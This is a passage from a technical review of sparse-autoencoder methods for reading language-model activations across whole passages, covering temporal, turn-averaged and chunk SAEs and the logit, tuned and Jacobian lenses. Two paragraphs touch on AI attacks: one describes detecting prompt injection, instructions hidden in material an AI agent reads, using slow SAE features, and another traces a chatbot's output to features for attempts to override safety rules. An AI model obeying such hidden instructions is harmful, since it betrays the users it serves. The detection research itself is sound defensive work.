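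The same researchers used garden-path sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb. When they grouped the words by the similarity of their SAE features, the groups suggested the misleading interpretation, in which "the old man" belongs together. This is weaker evidence, because words with similar features need not be grammatically connected. Also, the model has not read "the boat" when it reaches "man", so the activation at "man" can't contain a settled interpretation of the sentence.

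### A loss with no terms between positions

The position limit follows from the way SAEs learn. For a whole text, the loss with an L1 penalty is

Σₜ [‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + λ(z₁(t) + z₂(t) + …)]

where x(t) is the activation at position t and z₁(t) is the strength of feature 1 there. Each term of the sum contains quantities from only one position. Suppose feature A has strength 3 at one token, and the SAE can reconstruct the next activation equally well with strength 3 of A or strength 3 of another feature, B. The penalty at the next token is 3λ either way, so the loss gives no advantage to the feature that was already active.

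An ordinary SAE's training loss is a sum over individual tokens, so changing their order doesn't change the total. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained their ordinary SAEs on shuffled individual tokens. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, see ignoring token order as a basic flaw, because the meaning of a text tends to change slowly while its grammar varies from word to word. They think this flaw explains why so many SAE features have labels like "Sentence endings or periods".

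TopK applies its limit to each position separately, so it doesn't link positions either. BatchTopK links the activations in a batch, but only during training, and their order makes no difference. After training, two positions with identical activations get identical feature lists, whatever text surrounds them.

### The independence assumption

Lubana and colleagues argue that such a loss amounts to an assumption about language. Their argument treats the search for the lowest loss as a search for the most probable feature strengths given the activations. The reconstruction error then measures how well the strengths account for the activations. The sparsity penalty acts as a prior, meaning the probability of those strengths before anyone looks at the activations. Adding losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a penalty that is a sum over positions gives a prior that is a product:

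P(z(1), z(2), …, z(T)) ∝ exp(−λ|z(1)|) × exp(−λ|z(2)|) × … × exp(−λ|z(T)|)

Here z(t) is the set of feature strengths at position t, and |z(t)| is their sum. Because the joint probability is a product of one factor per position, the positions are independent. Under this prior, knowing that a text's first twenty tokens are about whales does not make a whale feature any more likely at the twenty-first. The factors also all have the same form, so the prior is the same at every position.

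The prior for the number of active features is therefore the same at every position too. TopK is the strictest case because it fixes that number. BatchTopK and JumpReLU let the number vary, but their priors don't make it more likely to rise as a text goes on. Lubana and colleagues also analyze features at the same position. With an L1 penalty, these are independent under the prior as well, so an active feature for dogs doesn't make a feature for barking more likely.

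If two neighbouring activations are similar, the encoder will usually find similar features in them, whatever the prior. The prior has more effect on which dictionary the SAE learns. If two dictionaries have the same error and sparsity, the loss is no lower for the one whose features stay active throughout a passage.

### How much activations share with their context

Lubana and colleagues tested whether real activations are independent across positions by running texts from the Pile through Gemma 2 2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the activation at one position, they found the combination of earlier activations that came closest to it. With 500 tokens of context, such combinations explained up to 80% of the variance. Some overlap would occur by chance, because an activation in Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and 500 random directions would explain about 22% of the variance of a random vector. The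 calculation also uses the current activation to find the best combination, so it measures how much the activation overlaps with its context, not how well one could predict it in advance. Even so, 80% is hard to reconcile with independence.

The researchers also compared each activation with the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity at a given distance varied with position in the text, which conflicts with a prior that is the same at every position.

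Their evidence against constant sparsity comes from an estimate of how many dimensions the activations occupy. For one position, they collect activations from many texts and compute

effective dimension = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the total squared length along different perpendicular directions. If the activations are spread equally over ten directions, each share is 0.1 and the result is 10. The effective dimension rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. They conclude that later activations need more concepts to explain them.

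This conclusion is less secure, because effective dimension describes a collection of texts rather than a single activation. Suppose every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn at random from 100 perpendicular ones. The effective dimension would be 100, although one feature would be enough to describe the activation at each position. A rising effective dimension could therefore mean that activations from different texts become less alike as each text develops its own subject, without any single activation containing more concepts.

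In another experiment, Lubana and colleagues split a model's activations on short stories into a part that changes slowly from token to token and a part that changes quickly, each with about half of the signal. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely the pattern of similarities between SAE feature lists matched each part. Three kinds of SAE scored between 0.35 and 0.37 for the slow part and 0.54 for the fast part. When they clustered a story's tokens by their features, they mostly got groups of related words rather than groups of tokens from the same event.

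These SAEs captured some slow content, but less of it. The result may also depend on the dictionary and the layer. The researchers trained all the SAEs themselves because publicly available ones gave very inconsistent results, and they worked near the middle of each model. About 81% of the way through Llama's layers, the part of the activation that their own method attributes to context no longer dominated. They suggest that ordinary SAEs may be better suited to late layers, where the model is preparing to predict the next token.

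### Abrupt changes in the active features

If an activation varies in more ways than an SAE has active features to describe, a gradual change in the activation can cause a sudden change in the list. Lubana and colleagues prove a version of this, which they call support switching. Suppose that the activations near some point lie on a smooth surface and can vary in m independent directions. A fixed set of K features can only reproduce a region with K dimensions. If K is smaller than m and the reconstruction is still accurate, the same set can't be active throughout that neighbourhood, so some nearby activations must have different features. (The proposition in the main text also includes K = m, but the proof only covers the case where K is smaller.)

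The small dictionary from the first section has horizontal, vertical and slanted features, and k = 1, so only the strongest feature is active. For the activation (4, 2.1), the horizontal strength is 4 and the slanted strength is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2.1 = 4.08, so the slanted feature is active. For (4, 1.9), the slanted strength is only 3.92, so the horizontal feature is active instead. The two activations are almost the same, yet they share no active features. Adding more directions would improve the reconstructions, but it would also create more boundaries where the active feature changes.

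Someone reading features along a passage could mistake such a switch for a change in what the model represents. Lubana and colleagues suggest that feature splitting may be an example of the same effect. We don't know how often the effect occurs in practice, because we can't tell from the effective dimension how many directions are available near a single activation.

### Context inside a single activation

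The best reply to the independence argument is that attention has already combined information across positions, so an SAE doesn't need to. By the middle of a model, the activation at one token can contain information from anywhere earlier in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues relied on this when they trained classifiers on the last token's activation alone to detect properties of whole texts. The 80% figure also supports the reply, since an activation that overlaps so much with its context can contain much of the same information.

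Some tokens seem to collect more of this information than others. Der and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Geva and colleagues that when a name has several tokens, models concentrate information about the person or thing at the last one. They also cite Gurnee and Tegmark, who found the same year that the activation at a full stop contains summary information about the preceding sentence beyond what other positions contain. Luo and colleagues observed something similar in an SAE variant that learns how long each feature's signal should last. Its longer-lasting features were active on punctuation and conjunctions more often than the frequency of those tokens would predict, while its shorter-lasting features tended to be active on nouns.

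An activation can even contain context that is no longer relevant. When Bhalla and colleagues joined four unrelated passages, some features from one passage stayed active in the next. They used an SAE variant trained to favour steady features, but its encoder still receives only one activation at a time, so the later activations must have contained something that kept those features active.

The encoder receives the activation from one token at a time, but its features can still represent properties of a longer passage. A feature for legal language or for an angry conversation can be active at a single comma if the activation there contains that information.

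### How long a feature's signal lasts

Luo and colleagues measured how long information about a feature remains in later activations. They trained two ordinary kinds of SAE on Pythia-160M, a small open model, and on Gemma 2 2B. Whenever a feature was active, they measured how far later activations extended in its direction, and compared this with the feature's average:

persistence after τ tokens = (average τ tokens later − overall average) / (average while active − overall average)

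If the overall average is 1, the average while the feature is active is 5, and the average ten tokens later is 2, then the persistence after ten tokens is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. A persistence of 1 would mean the signal had not faded, and 0 would mean it had returned to the overall average.

For comparison, the researchers combined sentences from different documents. Each sentence still made sense, but the combined text had no continuing subject. In both models, persistence decayed more slowly in real documents than in these mixtures, so part of the signal depended on the wider text. Persistence also varied widely between features.

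A second experiment tested whether the SAE's reconstruction at one token could be improved by adding the features that had been active τ tokens earlier, each with its own learned weight. Adding them reduced the error on new text, but by less as τ increased. Features taken from the mixed texts did not help.

Ordinary SAE features therefore do pick out directions that last. But the measurement concerns the activation, and the feature itself may no longer be active, because a signal too weak to pass the threshold drops the feature from the list. The second experiment suggests that this happens, since earlier features could improve the reconstruction only if the current list was missing something. The lasting signal may also come from slight overlap between feature directions. A passage about whales will later activate features for ships and oceans, and these may add to the signal along the whale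 direction.

### What one position still misses

A reading at one token can't include information from later text. If information gathers at full stops and at the ends of names, the reading also depends on which token the researcher chooses. For example, the activation at a sentence's last word may contain much less information about the sentence than the activation at the full stop after it.

The model also does not need to store a complete summary at any one position, because later tokens can use attention to retrieve details from earlier ones. A conversation may become steadily more hostile without any single activation representing the change, even if each one represents the current level of hostility.

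Even when an activation contains context, the SAE may not represent it usefully. Bhalla and colleagues joined three passages, taken from Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and an English translation of the Bhagavad Gita, and plotted the most active features of an SAE trained without any link between tokens. These features were active in all three and fluctuated almost from token to token, so they didn't show where one text ended and the next began.

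The researcher also has to combine the separate lists for each token. If a feature for anger is active on ten of a passage's forty tokens, the whole passage might be angry, or it might quote one angry person. The ten entries look the same in both cases, so the researcher has to go back to the text to tell which it is.

### Reading a 351-token turn

All this combining takes a great deal of work, even for a short text. One of the examples in Der and colleagues is a chatbot's 351-token outline for a blog post about safety in cars. Their ordinary SAE keeps an average of 128 features per token, so a turn of this length has

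351 × 128 = 44,928

feature activations at a single layer. At two seconds per label, reading them would take about 25 hours. The dictionary has only 32,768 features, so at least 12,000 of the entries must be repeats.

A researcher can shorten the list by adding up each feature's strength over the whole turn and keeping the 128 highest totals. When Der and colleagues did this, they found features for outline structure, business prose and the word "design", but none for cars or regulatory compliance, which were central to the text. The dictionary may lack suitable features, or their totals may have been too low to make the list. The researchers chose this example because it showed the problem clearly, so it is weak evidence of how often such gaps occur. They also tried ranking features by their highest strength at any token, but judged that those lists reflected a text's general character far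 less reliably.

Attribution graphs grow in the same way. Der and colleagues calculate that a graph covering four layers would start with about 128,000 candidate nodes for a 250-token conversation. Doubling the length of the conversation would double the number of nodes and about quadruple the number of possible connections between them.

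## How to get features that describe a whole passage

To describe a whole passage, a researcher needs one list of features for the span instead of one for each token. The simplest way to get it is to combine the per-token lists from an existing SAE. More involved methods train a new SAE that links the tokens through either its loss or its input.

### Combining token features afterwards

Pooling turns a feature's strengths across a span into one number. Sum pooling adds them up, which favours features that stay active over many tokens, while max pooling takes the largest, which favours features that are strongly active on even one token. Suppose a feature for polite wording has strength 1 on each of a letter's 100 tokens, and a feature for the name of a town has strength 20 on only one of them. The polite wording ranks first by sum, with 100 against 20, but the town ranks first by maximum,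 with 20 against 1. Dividing the sum by the number of tokens leaves the ranking within a text unchanged but makes long and short texts comparable.

Pooling needs no training and works with any public dictionary, but it can only rank features that were active on at least one token. If a feature is present throughout a passage but too weak to be included in any token's list of active features, its sum and its maximum are both zero.

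### Training neighbouring tokens to share features

Bhalla and colleagues change the loss so that some features vary less from one token to the next. Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its roughly 16,000 features for "high-level" content and trains on pairs of neighbouring tokens. The loss is

‖x − x̂_high‖² + ‖x − x̂‖² + α × contrast

where x̂_high is the reconstruction from the high-level features alone and x̂ is the reconstruction from all features. The first term rewards high-level features that capture as much of the activation as they can by themselves, which leaves the details to the rest of the dictionary. An SAE with one dictionary nested inside another is known as a Matryoshka SAE, after the Russian dolls.

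The contrast term links the tokens. Let zᵢ be the high-level strengths at one token and z′ᵢ those at the token before it. In a batch of N pairs, the term for pair i is

−log [exp(s(zᵢ, z′ᵢ)) / (exp(s(zᵢ, z′₁)) + … + exp(s(zᵢ, z′_N)))]

where s is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists with the same proportions and 0 for two lists with no features in common. A second term swaps the roles of the two tokens. The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of its own neighbour more than those of other tokens in the batch, most of which come from elsewhere.

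If the loss only rewarded similarity between neighbours, the SAE could minimize it by giving every token the same high-level features. The contrast prevents this by also penalizing similarity between different pairs. In a batch of two pairs, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69, when all the features are identical, and about 0.31 when they match within each pair but don't overlap between pairs.

To find out what the high-level features represent, Bhalla and colleagues took tokens from multiple-choice exam questions and trained classifiers on small numbers of SAE features to predict the question's subject, which question the token came from, and the token's part of speech. On both Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, classifiers using Temporal SAE features predicted the subject and the question clearly better than those using BatchTopK or ordinary Matryoshka features, with little or no loss on parts of speech.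 Reconstruction was only slightly worse, with 75% of the variance explained on Gemma against 76% for BatchTopK.

On Pythia, replacing the contrast in training with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points for the subject and 10 for the question. The choice of pairs also determines which kind of information the features capture best. Pairing each token with a random one from the preceding 25 instead raised accuracy by 11 points for the question but lowered it by 10 for the part of speech.

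These features can also help explore a dataset. Bhalla and colleagues averaged feature strengths over pairs of chatbot replies. In each pair, human raters had chosen one reply and rejected the other as more harmful. Features for crime and violence were more active on the rejected replies, as expected, but so were features for formal language and quotations. This led the researchers to notice that raters had often preferred a short, irrelevant reply to a longer, harmful one, so longer replies were more likely to be rejected.

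The contrast term doesn't produce slow features in every training run. Bhalla and colleagues measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Pythia, the average was 0.09 for high-level features and 0.17 for the others. Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAEs and got the opposite result on Pythia, with 0.18 for high-level features and 0.11 for the others, although their Gemma results agreed with the original results. A Temporal SAE still encodes one activation at a time, so a researcher has to pool its feature lists across tokens to describe a passage.

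### Separating what the context predicts

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method Lubana and colleagues propose, uses earlier activations directly. It splits the activation at each position into a part that the context can account for and a new part:

x(t) ≈ Dz_p(t) + Dz_n(t)

An attention module computes the predictable strengths z_p from the earlier positions. The current activation supplies the query, so it affects which earlier positions count but doesn't add its own content. An ordinary SAE encoder then describes the remainder, x(t) − Dz_p(t), with a few new features z_n. Training minimizes

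Σₜ [‖x(t) − D(z_p(t) + z_n(t))‖² + λR(z_n(t))]

where R is the sparsity penalty. Because only the new part has to be sparse, the loss rewards explaining as much as possible from context and using the limited number of features for what the current token adds. The assumption that features are independent across positions then applies only to the new part.

On web text, the two parts together explained 79% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance alone, compared with 66% for the new part. These figures make sense if the predictable part mostly contains what a text's activations have in common and the new part contains most of the differences between them.

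In the experiment that divided activations into slow and fast parts, the predictable strengths scored 0.75 on the slow part and 0.18 on the fast part. The new features scored 0.19 and 0.75, respectively. Ordinary SAEs scored at most 0.37 on the slow part. Some of this follows from the design, since any weighted average of earlier activations changes slowly. In a test with 50 synthetic stories, the predictable strengths were much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. This result is more informative, because a running average would blur the boundaries between events.

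The method is better for dividing a text into parts than for naming what each part is about, because the predictable strengths aren't sparse and so don't give a short list of labels. Neuronpedia has a page where anyone can enter a story and see which of its tokens have similar predictable strengths. The method also needs a large attention module, which Luo and colleagues put at about a billion parameters for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

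### A timescale for each feature

The Persistent SAE that Luo and colleagues introduce needs only one extra number per feature. Its encoder produces a sparse strength a(t) at each token, as usual, but the decoder works from a running state h(t):

h(t) = ρh(t − 1) + (1 − ρ)a(t)

The persistence ρ lies between 0 and 0.999, and training sets it separately for each feature. Suppose a feature has strength 10 at one token and 0 afterwards. With ρ = 0, its state is 10 at that token and 0 at the next. With ρ = 0.9, its state starts at 1 and takes about seven tokens to halve. A slow feature (one with high ρ) therefore has to be active repeatedly to reach a high state.

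The main part of the loss is the reconstruction error ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖², with x̂(t) decoded from the states. Training raises a feature's ρ if carrying the feature forward helps to reconstruct later activations, and lowers ρ if the leftover state only adds error, so nobody has to decide in advance which features should be slow. Most features became fast, and a small number became very slow. The FVE on Gemma 2 2B was 0.73, the same as for the researchers' own BatchTopK SAE. The states have more nonzero entries than the roughly 20 features active at a token, but keeping only 20 entries still gave reconstructions within the range of the standard SAEs.

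Luo and colleagues tested what the slow features track by joining exam questions from different subjects and training a classifier to predict the subject at each token. The classifier did almost as well with the slowest features as with features chosen using the correct subjects. But slow features are harder to label. On Gemma, the labels had a simulation score of 0.79 for the slowest 1% of features and 0.89 for the fastest half.

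The researchers also tried the method on prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in material that an AI agent reads. They ran records of failed attacks through Gemma 2 2B. They trained a classifier to detect the injection at the last token of the untrusted text, then applied it up to 350 tokens later. Fast features and ordinary SAE features worked best at first, but their performance fell towards chance at later tokens, while the states of slow features remained informative.

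The SAE keeps the states outside the model, so a high state 350 tokens later could mean that the model still represents the injection, or only that the feature was active earlier. When the researchers asked Gemma whether an injection had occurred, adding the slow features' directions to its activations changed the answer more consistently than adding other directions. This shows that the directions influence the answer, but not that the model had kept the information in those directions by itself.

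### Why averaging first gives a different result

The remaining method averages the activations in a span and encodes the average once. This can give a different list of features from encoding each token's activations first and then averaging the results, as a small example shows.

Suppose a passage has ten tokens. Each token has two word features of its own, both with strength 3, and all ten share a topic feature with strength 1. An SAE with k = 2 keeps the two word features at each token and drops the topic feature, so sum pooling gives 3 for each of the twenty word features and 0 for the topic. If the researcher instead averages the activations before applying the SAE, each word feature falls to 3/10 = 0.3, while the topic stays at 1. The topic then ranks first, and the SAE keeps it along with one of the tied word features.

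The example assumes that the feature directions are perpendicular, so no feature adds to another's strength, and that the encoder measures every strength exactly before TopK is applied. It also assumes that the same SAE works on single activations and on averages, and that no word feature occurs at more than one token. With k = 3, the SAE would keep the topic at every token, so the topic's total would be 10 and both methods would rank it first. If one word feature occurred at four tokens, its average would be 1.2 and would outrank the topic. Averaging therefore favours any feature that recurs, whether it represents a subject, formatting or a common word.

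### What an average loses

The average of a set of activations doesn't depend on their order, so a reply that refuses and then complies could have nearly the same average as one that complies and then refuses. The average still keeps some trace of the order, because attention has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each activation.

Averaging also dilutes brief events. A feature with strength 20 on ten tokens of a 500-token turn has an average of 0.4, so the feature for a threat made in one sentence could drop off the list. The average doesn't show where in the turn a feature was active, and an average of 5 could mean a strength of 5 throughout, or 10 for half of the turn and 0 for the rest.

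Averaging also gives every token equal weight, even though full stops and the ends of names seem to contain more information about the surrounding text. Der and colleagues leave open how this affects their method. But an average covers the whole span, so the researcher doesn't have to find the one token whose activation best summarizes it.

### Features for conversation turns

In June 2026, Der and colleagues trained SAEs on the averages of single conversation turns. For a turn of n tokens, the input and the loss are

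x̄ = (x(1) + x(2) + … + x(n)) / n

‖x̄ − x̂(x̄)‖²

The average of a turn's activations has as many numbers as a single activation, so existing SAE code works unchanged. The loss favors features that reconstruct what is common in a turn, and details that cancel out in the average don't affect it. The researchers ran replies from a large public collection of chatbot conversations through Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. The dictionaries match their ordinary SAE in size and sparsity, so the 351-token outline on car safety has about 128 active features instead of 44,928 entries (128 for each token).

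The table gives the squared error divided by the squared length of the original vectors, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1. The two columns aren't comparable, because averages vary less than single activations and are easier to reconstruct.

| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
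| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

The token SAE's error of 0.355 on averages shows that one assumption of the ten-token example fails in practice. Averages differ too much from single activations for a token dictionary to describe them well, so a researcher can't just run them through a public one. The turn-averaged SAE does far worse on single tokens, with an error of 1.799, which is higher than the error from returning zero.

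The nested and decoupled designs try to cover both. The decoupled design uses one SAE for the average and another for each token's difference from it, with 64 active features each. Removing a turn feature shifts every activation in the turn by the same amount, which leaves the differences unchanged. The researcher therefore can't trace effects from the turn features to the token features. The nested design uses a single SAE with the loss

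Σₜ ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖² + α‖x̄ − x̂_inner(x̄)‖²

where x̂_inner uses only the first 16,384 features. The loss rewards inner features that reconstruct the average and a full set that reconstructs each token. With α = 1, the nested SAE came close to both specialized SAEs.

In one of the researchers' examples, a chatbot says that the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 is 95, when the right answer is 88. The turn-averaged features included "Incorrect answers to digit-exclusion number puzzles" and "Confidently stating incorrect mathematical and numerical facts". The pooled token features covered digits and arithmetic but not the error. The first label is weak evidence that the feature detects errors, because chatbots often get such puzzles wrong, and a feature for the puzzle itself could get the same label. Checking whether the feature is still active when the answer is changed to 88 would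 distinguish the two explanations. The second label is better evidence, since that feature was also active on a claim that 119 is the largest prime below 100.

The SAE also gave sensible results for documents of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, about 150 times longer than the average training example. For a paper on drawing grass in 3D scenes, its features included computer graphics, which the token SAE missed. They also included deep learning and AI research, which have no obvious connection with a method for drawing each blade as a geometric object. Der and colleagues count both among the aspects of the paper that the features captured. They selected this document and one other from about 50.

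### Comparing turn features with pooled token features

For a broader test, Der and colleagues took 2,000 replies and asked a Claude model to describe each one in 24 fields, such as topic, tone and structure. A judge model then compared the labels of each SAE's top features with these descriptions. In one task, it received two lists of labels and chose the one that described the text more completely. In another, it was given one list and had to pick the right text out of ten.

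| Features | Right text out of ten | Wins for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 73.9% | 87.9% |
| Token, maximum | 95.0% | 67.0% |
| Token, sum | 87.0% | 60.2% |
| Nested, sum | 70.6% | 31.5% |
| Nested, maximum | 57.3% | 3.4% |

The two tasks call for different features. Max pooling brings up rare features for particular words, which identify a text but describe little of its overall character. The win rates are averages over comparisons with all four alternatives, including the weak nested lists. In direct comparisons with the token maximum, turn-averaged features won 79.7% of the time.

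The completeness test is somewhat unfair to the token SAE. The 24-field descriptions avoid quoting or paraphrasing the text, so they leave out much of the detail that token features capture. The labelling model also saw whole turns when labelling turn features, but text with individual tokens marked when labelling token features. Some of the gap may therefore come from the labels, which *AxBench* had already found to be a major weakness of SAE features. Labelling both kinds of feature from whole turns would help show how much.

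The result also depends on the judge. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the judge's answer, a common way to control its format, the win rate fell to 49.1%, about chance. Three other combinations of judge and format gave between 62.7% and 83.1%. The similarity between text embeddings of the labels and the descriptions, which needs no judge, was also higher for turn features than for the token sums, but only slightly (0.663 versus 0.647).

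### Attribution graphs with turns as units

Turn features make attribution graphs much smaller, because each node represents a feature in a whole turn. If the 250-token conversation with about 128,000 candidate nodes consists of ten turns, a graph of the same four layers has only 10 × 4 × 128 = 5,120. The strength of the connection from feature A to a later feature B is

W = (1/n) Σₜ A(t)g(t)

where n is the number of tokens in A's turn, A(t) is A's strength at token t, and g(t) is the change in B's average input for a small push along A's direction at that token. For a turn-averaged SAE, A(t) is the same at every token.

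Der and colleagues tested the graphs on a system prompt (the standing instructions that a chatbot receives) containing twelve unrelated paragraphs. One paragraph required step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Its share of the influence was 7.0% for the question "What is 347 multiplied by 28?", compared with 6.2% for a neutral question. The relevant paragraph's share rose for all eight questions, by 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points. These increases are small, and 7.0% is less than the 8.3% that an equal division would give, so the raw share doesn't identify the relevant instruction. Graphs from token and nested features showed similar increases.

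The difference was clearer in a second test, which used a 14-turn conversation where a chatbot first refused requests, then complied and finally produced repetitive nonsense. When the researchers traced the nonsense back through the turn-averaged graph, they reached features for attempts to override safety rules, nuclear weapons design and AI safety disclaimers. With pooled token features, they reached "chemical compound names" and "JSON". But this test covered only one conversation, and the researchers assembled the final graph by hand from about 1,300 nodes.

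They also checked individual connections in 300 conversations by pushing along A's direction and measuring the change in B's input. The predicted and measured effects agreed reasonably well for all three kinds of SAE, but least well for the turn-averaged one, which also left more of the model's computation unexplained. The nested SAE explained the most, which makes it a better choice for tracing causes, even though its lists did poorly in the judged comparison.

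### Features for fixed-length chunks

Conversation turns are natural units, but most text doesn't have them. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to ordinary documents by cutting them into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. They train on pairs of neighbouring chunks, A and B. The language model processes each chunk separately, so attention can't carry information from A into B's activations.

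Their Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs a chunk's own average, like a turn-averaged SAE. Their Cross-Chunk SAE has to predict the average of the other chunk:

½[‖x̄_B − x̂(x̄_A)‖² + ‖x̄_A − x̂(x̄_B)‖²]

Training to reconstruct a chunk's average still rewards features for any recurring words or formatting, while training to predict the neighbouring chunk's average rewards only features that help describe both chunks, such as a shared subject. A third version, Joint-Chunk, reconstructs a chunk's own average with all its features and predicts the neighbour's with half of them. Joint-Chunk explained 67% of the variance in the neighbour's average, compared with about 68% for a network with no sparsity limit, so the limit made predictions only slightly worse.

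Wang and colleagues trained these SAEs and two token SAEs on the same billion tokens from the Pile, using layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. Each had 65,536 features, with an average of 128 active. To count high-level features, they drew 1,000 at random from each dictionary and gave a judge model ten texts on which each feature was strongly active. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a meaning or function that no simple rule about wording could explain. In Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of the sampled features passed, compared with 17.2% in BatchTopK. The judge was given whole texts of 128 tokens without activation values to show which token had activated a token feature, so the test may have missed some token features that were meaningful but narrow.

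The retrieval test used pairs of chunks from the same document that had very few words in common. A trial succeeded if the SAE features of one chunk ranked the other among the top five of 749 candidates. Cross-Chunk succeeded 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token method, a Temporal SAE. This ability is useful, but the test closely matches Cross-Chunk's training, in which it predicts one chunk from another in the same document.

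In a test further from the training task, Wang and colleagues compared scientific papers by their features and measured what share of a paper's nearest neighbours came from the same field. Cross-Chunk scored 70.6%, the Temporal SAE 67.8%, BatchTopK 66.7% and Mean-Chunk 66.6%. Averaging alone did not improve the score, so Cross-Chunk's gain probably came from predicting the neighbouring chunk.

### Detecting backtracking without the word "wait"

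A reader can recognize backtracking, the revision of a plan, even when no particular word signals it. A feature that responds mainly to the word "wait" would miss the backtracking in Wang and colleagues' example, "The route is blocked; let's return and try another", and would respond wrongly to "Please wait by the entrance", which involves no backtracking.

For each SAE, the researchers selected the feature that best detected backtracking in a set of generated passages. They set its threshold so it was active on at most 5% of unrelated documents. A language model then rewrote 100 new passages to keep the backtracking but remove the words typical of it. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the features from both token SAEs detected under 5%.

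The test is harder for the token SAEs by design, because the rewriting removed the words that most strongly activated their features but did not target the chunk features in the same way. Wang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that someone searching for examples of reasoning also needs to find those without obvious words. That goal is reasonable, but it means the 66% figure applies only to backtracking in texts without such words. On the original passages, the Temporal SAE had the highest recall across five kinds of reasoning.

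A second set of rewritten passages, the decoys, kept the typical words but removed the reasoning. Wang and colleagues average the share of decoys a feature rejects with the share it detects of the examples that keep the reasoning without the typical words. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the Temporal SAE 25.9%, while three versions of Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never activates would score 50%, since it would miss every example and reject every decoy. By this measure, the chunk features detect reasoning, but much less reliably than the backtracking result suggests.

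The scoring rule also affects the comparison. A token feature counted as detecting a document if it exceeded its threshold at any one token, so a stray "wait" was enough to trigger it. When the researchers averaged the token features over chunks of 128 tokens and reset the thresholds, BatchTopK's rejection rate for the backtracking decoys rose by 24 percentage points, but its detection rate for the original passages fell by 31 points.

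## How to read an activation as words and short phrases

A lens is a fixed map that turns an activation into a ranked list of words or tokens, so it doesn't need the labels that SAE features do. Older lenses return only single tokens, while some newer ones return longer words or short phrases. All of them work from the activation at one position, so they can loosen the vocabulary and relation limits but not the position limit.

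### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes the model's last step, which normally turns the final vector into next-token probabilities, and applies it to an activation h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

where W_U is the model's final matrix and norm rescales the vector first. The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing. This works well near the end of the model, where most of the final vector is already in place. In earlier layers, the model may represent the same concepts in other directions, and the list often contains meaningless fragments.

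The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, made up of a linear map and a constant vector. Training adjusts both so that the readout matches the model's actual next-token prediction. This makes the tuned lens good at predicting the output from early layers, but the readout can hide intermediate steps. Suppose the answer to a question is "red", and the model must first identify the subject as Mars. Training rewards a readout of "red" at every layer, even at layers where the model has only identified Mars.

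Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, saw this happen in Anthropic's chat model Claude Sonnet 4.5. On a question of this kind, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red", but before the 58% mark it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea". In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's linear map changed almost nothing. Its advantage over the logit lens there came from the constant vector, which is the same for every activation and so contains no information about the text.

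### How the Jacobian lens works

The alternative that Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026 is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It measures what the model becomes more likely to write, now or later, when an activation changes slightly. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. Here, each entry gives the change in one number of a final vector per unit of change in one number of the activation. The researchers average these matrices for each layer ℓ:

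J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t)

The average covers many texts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onward. To read an activation, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves the activation h unchanged. Each row of W_U J_ℓ is the J-lens vector for one token. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of its vector with h.

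Later positions matter because a model often computes information before using it. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited reviews. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", although the next word is "plays". A derivative covering only the next token would mostly miss this. Nanda also notes that, in the quantitative tests, versions of the J-lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens.

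Averaging over texts separates what a direction generally stands for from its use in one text. Suppose a small push along a direction raises the score of "France" by 1 in each of 100 texts. In only one of them, a question about capitals, it also raises the score of "Paris" by 5. The average effect is 1 for "France" and 0.05 for "Paris", so the lens returns "France". If the lens used only the Jacobian for that question, "Paris" would come first.

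The use of derivatives also explains why this method differs from the tuned lens. As Nanda puts it, the tuned lens's fitted map estimates what the final layer usually contains when the activation contains basketball, including anything later layers compute from it. A derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that later computation.

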